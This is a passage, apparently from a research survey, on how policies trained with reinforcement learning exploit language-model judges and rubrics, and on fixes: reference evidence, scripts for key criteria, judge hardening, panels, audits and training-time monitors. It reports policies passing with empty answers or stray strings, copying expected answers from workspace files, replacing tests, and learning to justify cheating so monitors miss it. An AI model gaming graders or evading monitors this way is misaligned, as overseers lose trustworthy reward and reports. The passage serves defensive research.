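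Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can keep rewarding the habit when another drops out. If three criteria express the same requirement and each independently drops out half the time, all three are absent in only one in eight steps. The researchers also tested a version that groups similar criteria and drops each group as a whole. This version improved the reference judge's score and reduced false credit at every model size in both domains.

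Ordinary dropout can remove a rubric's essential criterion. The contract rubric has four criteria and dropout must keep at least three, so it removes at most one. When it removes the notice period, the wrong summary scores 1.0 and the honest one 0.63, even if the judge would have seen the error. A developer could exempt the essential criterion from dropout, but the paper doesn't test this.

The same experiments include the closest thing to a direct test of reweighting during training. A method called POW3R gives more weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differ most, since those are the most informative. On the medical benchmark, its score peaked at 31.0 and then fell, as it did in the run with ordinary weights. Its late score was 27.0, below the ordinary run's 28.2, and its false credit was higher, at 42.2%. The researchers suspect that the criteria on which answers differ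 most are often the ones the policy is just learning to exploit.

This is one run of one method with its published default settings, and POW3R was not designed to prevent reward hacking. The result is evidence against POW3R's approach of giving more weight to whichever criteria separate the answers. It doesn't settle what happens when a developer puts more weight on correctness, as one would for the contract rubric.

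### Weights fitted to labels

There is better evidence that reweighting can bring a judge closer to a chosen standard. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated how judges compare answers on individual attributes from how they weight those attributes. They had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, and choose an overall winner for each pair. They then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

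For four judges, they compared this with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows percentage agreement with the labels.

| Judge | Original | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Reweighted, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 65.70 | 67.78 | 72.94 | 69.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 66.43 | 70.80 | 73.50 | 71.58 |
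| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 70.96 | 72.46 | 75.65 | 74.29 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 64.81 | 70.16 | 68.48 | 72.04 |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges when labels were scarce. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on the three Qwen judges. Cao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can then make changes that a weighted sum of fixed comparisons can't express, which is the same limit that applies to a missed notice period.

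The experiment did not involve training a policy or searching for exploits, so it shows the improvement only on ordinary answers. Reweighting also worked partly because judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. However, they agreed on only 64.2% of comparisons for factual accuracy and 66.0% for correctness of the final answer, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Giving correctness more weight would therefore make the verdict depend more on some of the judgements on which judges agree least.

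Writing the priorities into the prompt is not equivalent to reweighting the criteria, because telling the judge that the notice period matters most doesn't guarantee how much it will count. Cao and colleagues gave judges the six most important attributes as a rubric and let them reach an overall verdict. For Qwen3.5-4B, agreement with the labels rose, but the judge's apparent weights moved further from the target.

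None of these experiments tested reweighting by changing only the weights after a search had found an exploit and then running the same search again. A developer who has stored the judge's score on each criterion can, with almost no extra effort, use a standard linear program to check whether any non-negative weights rank the honest answers above every exploit found so far. If no such weights exist, reweighting can't repair the reward. If they do exist, the developer still has to repeat the search with the new weights, as after any other repair.

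## Making the judge harder to fool

If no set of weights ranks the honest summary above the exploits, the developer has to change the scores themselves. They can give the judge more evidence, let a program make some of the decisions, retrain the judge, add more judges or revise the rubric. Giving the judge more evidence takes the least work.

### Evidence for the judge

If the prompt includes clause 14.2 of the contract, a judge grading summary C can check the 30-day figure by comparing two numbers instead of guessing. Similarly, a judge that sees only an agent's final message can't tell whether the agent sent an email, but a log of the tool calls or a copy of the outbox would show whether it did.

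Reference answers help most when the judge couldn't have solved the task itself. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without references wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. References also improve rubrics. A policy trained on rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, about four points below the policy whose rubrics came from references.

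But a judge can pass an empty answer even when its prompt contains the right one, as the single-word exploits showed. Li and colleagues found a related failure when they trained a small policy against General-Verifier, a judge that compares answers with a reference. It had accepted almost none of the strings from their search, yet all five training runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 answers in each were false positives. When an answer broke off before its conclusion, the judge supplied the missing result in its own reasoning and then passed the answer. A developer could guard against this by requiring the judge to quote the figure it is grading and using a script to check that the quotation appears in the answer.

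References can also be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running a system in which one language model, the optimizer, rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the changes that improve the agent's grades. In one case, a bug in the code that loaded human reviewers' labels marked a contract as compliant, although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

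The policy must not have access to the judge's evidence. Some of Wahi's agents copied the expected answers from files in their workspace, which gave them a perfect score on 47 contract cases. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. The copying was discovered because one case had a faulty expected answer, a full stop that no honest review would have flagged. Wahi now plants such impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

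### Reasons before the score

Having the judge give its reasons before its score takes almost no extra work. A language model writes its output in sequence, so reasons that come after the score can't influence it. Wahi had a judge grade 54 code repositories from 1 to 5 and tried to bring its grades closer to a set of reference grades. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric lowered exact agreement from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the reasons before the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised it to 51.9%.

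This is a small experiment. The best version matched the reference grades on 28 repositories, compared with 25 for the original version. A model calibrated to human grades supplied 39 of the 54 reference grades. Agreement was 80% on the 15 repositories used for tuning, so a developer who had tested only on those would have greatly overestimated the agreement on other repositories.

Zhou's arithmetic experiment, in which the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, is stronger evidence that order matters. But Zhao and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably stop judges from accepting empty answers and sometimes made the problem worse. The important step seems to be having the judge commit to something checkable before it grades.

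### A program for the load-bearing criterion

In the contract example, a script can extract the notice period from the summary and compare it with clause 14.2, while the judge scores clarity and completeness. As long as the script extracts the right number, the incorrect "30 days" earns no credit, however the summary phrases it.

Wahi argues that programs should make the final decision wherever they can check something, so in his system a program's rejection always overrides the judge's approval. A program checks each proposed change first, and the judge then reviews the text of the change. If both approve, the system applies the change, tests the agent again, and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

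Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes that the judge had approved but that made the agent worse, in one case lowering its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases support measuring results instead of relying on a judge's opinion. The total of 13 is less persuasive because it includes two changes that exceeded a limit on examples, though they may have complied with a looser limit in the optimizer's own instructions, and one incident that, by Wahi's account, only a human audit caught.

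That incident shows that the code around a judge needs testing too. The optimizer had replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the script filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because the reference grades averaged close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as its best version.

Programs also reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. One of Wahi's checks passed an agent's quotation only if the words it shared with the passage a reviewer had marked made up at least half of the distinct words in the two passages combined. If the reviewer marked 40 distinct words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered, the overlap would be 45%, and a correct answer would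 fail.

A grading program sometimes accepts wrong answers because it checks too little. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models were supposed to work out a logical rule, but the program only checked whether their predictions were right. One model learned to list the predictions without finding a rule, and did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A verifier designed to block this shortcut kept the reward close to true performance. Another program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

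When a program and a judge grade the same criterion, the rule for combining their verdicts determines which errors remain. The table uses the error rates Gupta and Joshi report for a program and a judge on a set of maths problems. Those rates are treated here as shares of the wrong and of the right answers, and the program and the judge are assumed to make errors independently.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
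|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0% | 10.4% |
| Judge alone | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Pass if either passes the answer | 33.6% | 1.7% |
| Pass only if both pass the answer | 0% | 24.9% |

Developers often let either the program or the judge pass an answer, consulting the judge only when the program has rejected it. One such system, with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. But nobody reported how often that judge accepted wrong answers, and under this rule every wrong answer that the judge accepts gets full reward. For a criterion such as the notice period, it is safer to let the program decide alone and to improve its handling of unusual formats.

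A program can't replace the judge for every decision. One contract clause in Wahi's tests contained a stray semicolon and a forbidden 36-month term with automatic renewal. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for missing the semicolon. Wahi has no programmatic remedy for a judge that mistakes the less serious fault for the more serious one.

### Training the judge on its mistakes

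A developer who has found exploits can label them as wrong and train the judge on them. Zhao and colleagues did this after their training run collapsed. They started from 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of the questions, they had gpt-4o-mini write a new solution and kept only its first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these sentences wrong and made sure that none matched the ten strings they planned to test. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, which they call Master-RM, on the combined data.

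On a general question set, the 7-billion-parameter version accepted none of the ten strings. On a harder set, it accepted a colon 2.9% of the time, while the larger version accepted a comma 5.1% of the time. The smaller version's agreement with human graders was 0.90 (Cohen's kappa), among the highest of the judges tested, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

The added fragments explain only part of the improvement. The judge that other researchers had trained on the original 160,000 answers alone accepted the strings only 0.1% of the time on the general set. On the harder set, however, adding the fragments lowered the smaller model's acceptance of a blank space from 11.5% to 0.1%.

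They made much less difference against new strings. Li and colleagues tested both judges with strings they had found by searching against other models. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string in the pool fooled the judge.

| Dataset | Original training data | With the added fragments (Master-RM) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (olympiad maths) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.8% | 9.6% |
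| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Multi-subject questions | 2.5% | 2.3% |

Both judges resisted these strings better than general-purpose models did, and neither accepted a complete wrong solution when Li and colleagues added the strings to it. But the extra training protected the judge mainly against strings like the ones used in that training.

Li and colleagues then hardened several judges using the strings from their own search. Half of their 10,000 training examples were correct answers with untidy formatting, included so that the judge would not learn to reject everything odd. The other half were wrong answers, some of which consisted only of a string. The choice of strings made a very large difference for Omni-Judge. The next table shows how each version handled 572 strings from model families not used in its training.

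| Strings used in training | Questions on which an unseen string worked | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.5% |
| The ten most effective | 98.2% | 100% |
| Five, each of a different type | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| Ten, covering all nine types | 4.0% | 100% |
| Fifty, most of them of two types | 99.9% | 100% |
| All 265, sampled without regard to type | 32.3% | 100% |
| All 265, with each type sampled equally | 10.0% | 100% |

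Training on the ten most effective strings made the judge far easier to fool with other strings. Those ten were probably variations on one trick, and the judge may have learned to reject that trick and accept everything else. A developer who trains a judge on the most successful exploits from a search could therefore make it worse without noticing, because a test on the same strings would show near-perfect resistance. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the differences are very large.

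The hardened judges only partly resisted new searches. Li and colleagues repeated their search on two other models with a different random seed and found 3,954 new strings. At least one of these fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B judge on 10.3% of questions, compared with 0.4% for the earlier unseen strings. For the best version of Omni-Judge, the rate rose only from 10.0% to 12.3%. Part of the increase comes from the larger pool, which gives more chances for a string to work.

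They also searched directly against two hardened judges and found no exploits in 50 attempts on Omni-Judge and 807 on Qwen3-30B. But strings from other models still fooled both judges on more than 10% of questions, so the direct search had missed some exploits. Its failure is especially weak evidence of robustness for Omni-Judge, because the same kind of search had found only 35 working strings before the hardening, each effective on a single question.

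The best evidence that hardening works comes from training policies against the judge. Li and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter policy on competition maths, ten times against the original Qwen3-30B judge and ten times against the hardened one. On average, 655 of the 8,000 answers in a run were false positives with the original judge, compared with 42 with the hardened one. Five runs with the original judge passed a threshold of 200 false positives, and none with the hardened judge did. Most of the false positives were empty answers, an exploit the policy discovered during training. Hardening therefore also protected against an exploit that the search had not supplied, although it closely resembled strings in the hardened judge's training set.

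Two of the ten hardened runs still ended with answers averaging under 30 words. The policy was also tiny, and a larger one might gain less from the hardening, since a policy with 7 billion parameters produced at most 191 false positives even against the original judge. The experiment provides little evidence about plausible wrong answers, such as a well-written summary with the wrong notice period.

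Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, offer a way to find such answers. Their method, REFORM, works on reward models trained on pairs of better and worse answers. To find bad answers with high scores, they first train a model on the pairs with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step this model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks the token that maximizes

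reward model's score + α × log(probability of the token),

where α controls how natural the text stays. The result should be a fluent bad answer that the reward model overrates. A mirror-image procedure finds good answers with low scores. They keep only the cases that the reward model ranks wrongly against the original pair, add them to the training data with the correct ranking, and train the reward model again.

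This enlarged the training data by about 10%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three pairs and nine pairs. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy when a language model padded the test answers, repeated harmful phrases in them or misspelled words, but not when it put words in capitals.

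Pathmanathan and Huang chose those four changes in advance and did not rerun their search on the retrained model, so it is unknown whether a second search would find as many errors. They don't claim general robustness. The method also assumes that the reversed model's answers are bad. If some are good, the reward model learns to reject them. Holding a known error fixed, as in the search before training, avoids this risk.

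### Several judges

A panel of judges helps only as far as their errors are independent. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The average error of k judges then has variance

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For independent judges φ is zero, and the variance is σ²/k. The panel is therefore worth as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. As k grows, this approaches 1/φ, so if the correlation is 0.5, no panel is worth more than two.

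In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlated among nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates.

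In three further tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, but a few hundred labels may be more useful than eight more judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one method that helped on one test and hurt on another.

Using judges from different companies didn't help much either. Judges from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different ones, and the pair with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

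Many of these items were ambiguous, and judges may agree with each other against the human majority when no answer is clearly right. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% for independent judges.

When judges supply a reward, the errors they share matter more than their average error rate. Suppose each judge accepts 30% of summaries with a wrong notice period. The judges' errors could all be independent, or 15% of the wrong summaries could fool every judge, with the remaining errors independent. The second case gives a correlation of 0.41 between any two judges' errors, close to the one Kohli measured.

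| Panel and rule | Wrong summaries accepted, independent errors | Wrong summaries accepted, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 30% |
| Three judges, majority | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Nine judges, majority | 9.9% | 16.0% |
| Three judges, all must accept | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| Nine judges, all must accept | 0.002% | 15.0% |

When judges share some of their errors, no panel's error rate falls below 15%. Search makes this worse because it moves the policy towards summaries that fool every judge. Once the policy writes only those summaries, the panel accepts all of them, however many judges it has. Zhou's unanimous panel of three showed the same weakness.

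A panel whose judges must all agree also rejects more good answers. If each judge independently rejects 5% of correct summaries, a panel of three rejects 14% and a panel of nine rejects 37%. Larger panels also require more judge calls. Two or three judges whose errors differ on the most important criterion are therefore a better choice than nine popular ones. Before training, a developer can use the wrong answers collected for the search to measure how correlated the judges' errors are. Gupta and Joshi describe a method of combining votes that accounts for shared errors. It blocked two known exploit strings, but they found no test of it in reinforcement learning.

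### Rubrics that change during training

None of these fixes helps when the rubric leaves something out, as the medical rubrics did with excessive length.

One response is to revise the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a language model compare answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turn the differences into new criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, also uses the policy's recent answers to update its rubrics during training. If a policy started restating every clause of a contract, such a comparison could produce the criterion "leaves out clauses the reader doesn't need".

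A new criterion can only cover a fault that the comparing model detects, and it only works if the judge can grade it. If both models miss the wrong notice period, changing the rubric at every step may not correct the error. Wahi's four unsuccessful rounds of rewriting show that repeated revision can fail, although he was trying to make a judge more accurate, not to fill gaps in a rubric.

A bad revision can do more harm than a missing criterion. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the meaning of the criteria lowered a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less damage. Selecting the criteria on which the current answers differ most is also risky, because it resembles the reweighting method that increased false credit in the dropout experiments.

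Wahi suggests testing each new rule by asking whether it would still be right if every case in the test set were replaced. "Must not say 30 days" fails because it describes one exploit, and the policy can switch to 60. "States the notice period given in the termination clause" passes because it applies whatever the notice period is. His system also limits how many rules each round can add, since a long list of narrow rules amounts to memorizing past cases.

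Changing the rubric changes the reward scale, so 0.7 under one rubric isn't comparable with 0.7 under the next. To see whether the policy is improving, a developer needs a fixed set of criteria that is kept out of training. Comparing answers and writing criteria also adds language-model calls throughout the run.

### Which errors each fix removes

| Fix | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
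|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer or source documents | Wrong guesses about facts that the answer alone can't settle | Empty answers that the judge completes itself; errors in the reference | Obtaining and checking references; longer prompts |
| Tool results or the state of the environment | Claims of work the agent didn't do | Whatever the record omits or the agent can alter | Recording the results and keeping them out of the agent's reach |
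| Reasons, or the judge's own answer, before the score | Scores that the judge justifies only afterwards | Faults the judge misunderstands or ranks wrongly | Longer judge output |
| Program that decides the load-bearing criterion | The judge's false positives on that criterion | Correct answers in unexpected forms; anything the program doesn't check | Writing and testing a program for each kind of task |
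| Training the judge on exploits | Known exploits and close relatives | New types of exploit; possibly more of them if the examples are too alike | A search, labelled examples and a new test of the judge |
| Several judges | Errors peculiar to one judge | Errors the judges share, which a search will favour | One call per judge; more rejected good answers if all must agree |
| Rubrics that change during training | Faults the rubric had left out | Faults the judge can't detect; badly written new criteria | Repeated comparisons of answers; rewards on a changing scale |

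## Catching and correcting exploitation during training

Every fix leaves some of the judge's errors in place, and the policy may learn to exploit them over a long training run. Developers therefore also need to detect and correct exploitation during training. They can't detect it from the judge's scores, which rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge.

### What the training record can't show

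Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes accepts wrong ones. They prove that no monitor can tell whether the accepted answers include errors using only the training record, even if that record contains every prompt, answer and verdict and the policy's parameters and gradients. Even a developer who knows that errors exist can't reliably pick them out. For any accepted answer, the record is consistent with a possible truth under which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time. No correction based on the record alone can guarantee that accepted errors become rarer without also making correct answers rarer.

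The proof relies on the fact that training never uses the correct answer. Suppose a judge accepts both "90 days" and "30 days" as a contract's notice period. The training record would be the same whichever figure was right, so nothing computed from it can depend on which one is right. An alarm based on the record would go off as often in a run without errors as in a run full of them. A correction that makes "30 days" rarer helps if the correct period is 90 days and does harm if it is 30.

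Anyone can settle the question by reading clause 14.2, which is in the prompt, but doing so means applying a standard of correctness that the verdicts don't contain. A developer needs this independent information, which can come from a person, a script or another model. A KL penalty doesn't supply it, because the penalty uses only the policy and the verifier.

The results assume that the verifier stays fixed, that it accepts every correct answer, and that nobody adds correctness labels to the record. For the result about corrections, Moya and colleagues also treat training as a smooth process without sampling noise. The limits still apply when a judge rejects correct answers, as real judges do, because these errors only make the record less conclusive. However, the limits are on what can be guaranteed, and a signal can still work well in practice if the assumptions it relies on about good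 answers happen to be true.

Correctness can rise or fall as reward rises, even when some of the progress is real. If the acceptance rate goes from 50% to 80% while the share of errors among accepted answers goes from 30% to 60%, correct accepted answers fall from 35% to 32% of the total. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the change in correctness depended on the initial share of errors among accepted answers. When that share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

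### Comparing the judge with a reference panel

The most direct warning signal is a growing gap between the training judge's reward and a reference panel's. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, each comparison took 900 gradings by frontier models and showed when real progress had stopped. The training judge's reward alone did not show this, because in all four main runs it peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before.

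The panel has to resist the tricks that fool the training judge. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and penalized answers that a judge flagged as cheating. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the policy learned to evade it. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A panel can therefore miss much of what the training judge misses, so a small gap between the two is weaker evidence of safety than a large gap is of trouble.

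### The policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no other model. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions. It then computes how probable each answer is with the rubric and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

Δ = average of [ℓ(answer, without rubric) − ℓ(answer, with rubric)].

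If a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, Δ is ln(0.45/0.60), or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, Δ rises to −0.09. A value near zero means that the policy writes much the same way whether or not it is shown the rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap stopped closing midway through training with the weak judge but kept closing until the end with the strong one. For three sizes of policy trained against the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best value would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the judge's best value. Both losses are small because the panel's reward fell slowly after its peak.

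The signal works only if the policy already writes good answers when it sees the rubric; otherwise it is misleading. This policy met that condition. On medical prompts, the panel scored answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, at least 0.45 above the policy's highest score without it.

A bad rubric also makes the signal misleading. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap and the panel's rubric-based reward both indicated steady progress, but when the panel graded without the rubric, it mostly preferred the untrained policy's answers. To notice this, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the rubric.

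### Reading the training log

Wang and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could examine the log and find the biases they had planted in CHERRL. The agent saw each answer with its prompt, rubric, training step and total score, but not the clean grade, the bonus or anything else about how the judge had reached the score. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a habit that might be earning reward, wrote code to count it, and narrowed down the step at which it began to spread.

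| Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part layout | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

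The agent flagged all six exploited runs, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because the three-part layout spread slowly. The fixed monitor judged samples from 16 checkpoints one at a time and missed half of the runs, even though it could also read the policy's reasoning. A warm closing, for example, looks suspicious only when it starts to appear across many answers. General-purpose coding agents with the same log also flagged all six, but their estimates were less accurate.

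This doesn't contradict the limits above, because the agent applies its own standard for a good answer. It is therefore better suited to finding odd habits than factual errors. Each run also had a single, fairly conspicuous bias, and the agent examined the log after training had finished. The comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all six runs had been exploited.

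### Changing the form and keeping the content

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) presents the Evaluator Stress Test, which checks whether a high score depends on presentation. A program makes five versions of an answer with different formatting, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and five with different wording but the same formatting. The judge grades all the versions. If F is the average score loss from reformatting and C is the average loss from rewording, the test statistic is F/(F + C), with a tiny constant added to the denominator. An answer that loses 0.3 from reformatting and 0.1 from rewording gets 0.75, above the paper's preferred threshold of 0.6, so the test flags it.

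The paper reports a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that people also considered exploits) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploits that the test flagged). It presents these as overall results on language tasks, but they match the results for its best combination of task and judge. Across all eight combinations, precision averages about 72% and recall about 76%. On conventional reinforcement-learning tasks such as video games, where the test alters things like the simulated physics instead, precision was 78.4% and recall 81.7%. The full detection system, which also tracked how well the judge agreed with people, gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline.

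The test needs human-labelled examples to set its threshold, and rewrites that preserve the meaning. It normally flagged 6.2% of legitimate answers, but 18.3% when the rewrites failed automatic checks for preserved meaning. About 17% of the answers in the study were exploits, so at the higher rate more than half of the flags would be false.

For a contract summary, the bigger problem is that the test can't detect an error the judge accepts in both formats. If the judge accepts an incorrect "30 days" in bullet points, it will probably accept it in a paragraph too, so the score won't change.

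### Spending a limited number of audits

A developer with a source of correct labels can also change the training. Moya and colleagues propose an update that makes the exploits found by audits less likely. They first remove any part of the update that would change how fast the verifier's acceptance rate rises. If acceptance keeps rising at the same rate while exploits become rarer, correct answers must become more common. This holds only if the verifier accepts every correct answer and the correction reduces exploits more than the reward increases them.

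The correction was tested on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. In this toy task with perfect audits, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to prevent most of the exploitation.

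*Audit Where Hacks Pay* asks which answers to audit when the stronger verifier can't check them all, and what reward to give an exploit it catches. Its method adds four steps to each round of GRPO:

1. The cheap verifier grades every answer, giving a to those that pass and b to those that fail.
2. A script sorts the groups by their number of passes, from fewest to most.
3. The stronger verifier checks all the passes in the first group, then in the next, until it has used its budget, which is a fixed share of all passes.
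4. Each exploit it catches gets a reward of 2b − a instead of a, and GRPO then computes the advantages as usual.

The new reward is as far below b as a is above it, so the paper calls it a reflected penalty. If a = 1 and b = 0, and three answers in a group of eight pass, all of them exploits, the group's mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. After the audit, each exploit gets −1, so the mean becomes −0.375 and the standard deviation stays the same.

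| | Before the audit: reward | Advantage | Exploits get b: reward | Advantage | Exploits get 2b − a: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three exploits | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.29 |
| Five failures | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.77 |

Every advantage changes sign. Correcting the grade to b instead would make all eight rewards equal, so the policy would learn nothing from this group while still learning from exploits in unaudited groups. The reflected penalty also makes the five ordinary failures more likely. That isn't desirable in itself, but it gives the policy a chance to find honest answers. If one of the three passes is genuine, its advantage rises from 1.29 to 1.88, and the two exploits get −1.46 each.

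The order of the audits matters because an exploit gets the largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of eight, the advantage is 2.65 for a lone pass, 1.29 for each of three passes, and 0.38 for each of seven. Groups with few passes also take fewer checks, and in the coding experiments they were more likely to contain exploits. Early in training, 55% to 63% of checks in these groups caught an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly chosen groups.

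Those experiments trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the model could replace the tests with its own. At the start, about a quarter of its answers were exploits. The stronger verifier, the real test suite, checked a third of the answers that passed. All three audit rules used the same penalty. The table gives the range over three training runs for the random rules.

| Audit rule | Exploits in the last 10 of 40 steps |
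|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to zero in all three runs |
| Whole groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Individual answers at random | 46% to 56% |
| No audits | 53% |

Auditing low-pass groups first also used about half as many checks as the random rules, because the budget shrank as exploits disappeared. In a second environment, where Qwen2.5-3B had to reach a target number with arithmetic, exploits made up 0.08% of answers late in training when low-pass groups were audited first and 50.12% when random groups were audited.

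Random audits can work if the developer enlarges each correction to make up for the unchecked answers. In the arithmetic environment, two such methods reduced exploits, but the policies' solve rates on new problems were 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with low-pass audits. Checking every pass gave results within about two points of low-pass audits, which needed only 28% as many checks. The extra noise from random selection therefore seems to have caused the lower solve rates.

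Audits fail if they check too few passing answers. When a tenth were checked, exploits still made up 40% and 45% of answers late in training in two coding runs, while checking a fifth was enough in two others. A developer can estimate in advance whether an audit will check enough answers by applying its rule to a sample from the starting policy and adding up the advantages that exploits would still receive. The sign of that total correctly predicted whether exploitation would persist in 33 of 39 runs.

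All of this evidence comes from code and number tasks with a reliable stronger verifier, not from judged prose, and each run lasted only 40 steps. The exact change of sign requires all failing answers to have the same reward, but a rubric reward has no single pass or fail grade. For the contract summary, the method would work best as an audit of the notice period alone, with a person or a script checking it against clause 14.2. If a language model did the audit, the policy could learn to exploit that model's errors instead.

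### Penalizing or discarding flagged answers

Wong and colleagues studied a monitor that checks every answer but is unreliable. They used two kinds, a prompted judge and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. When the monitor flagged an answer, training either subtracted a penalty from its reward or discarded the answer.

Most runs on programming problems still ended in exploitation under a simple penalty. Policies trained against the judge learned to justify their cheating. The share of exploits with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with a printed list of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Simulated judges that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well as the real ones, because their errors were random and gave the policy no pattern to learn. The real judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more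 capable ones lost less of it during training.

False alarms matter because they lower the reward for honest work. In this environment, passing the tests earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5, and the standard penalty was also worth 3. Let r be the share of exploits that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. An exploit then earns 3.5 − 3r on average and an honest attempt 0.5 + 3s − 3f, so honesty pays better only if

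r − f > 1 − s.

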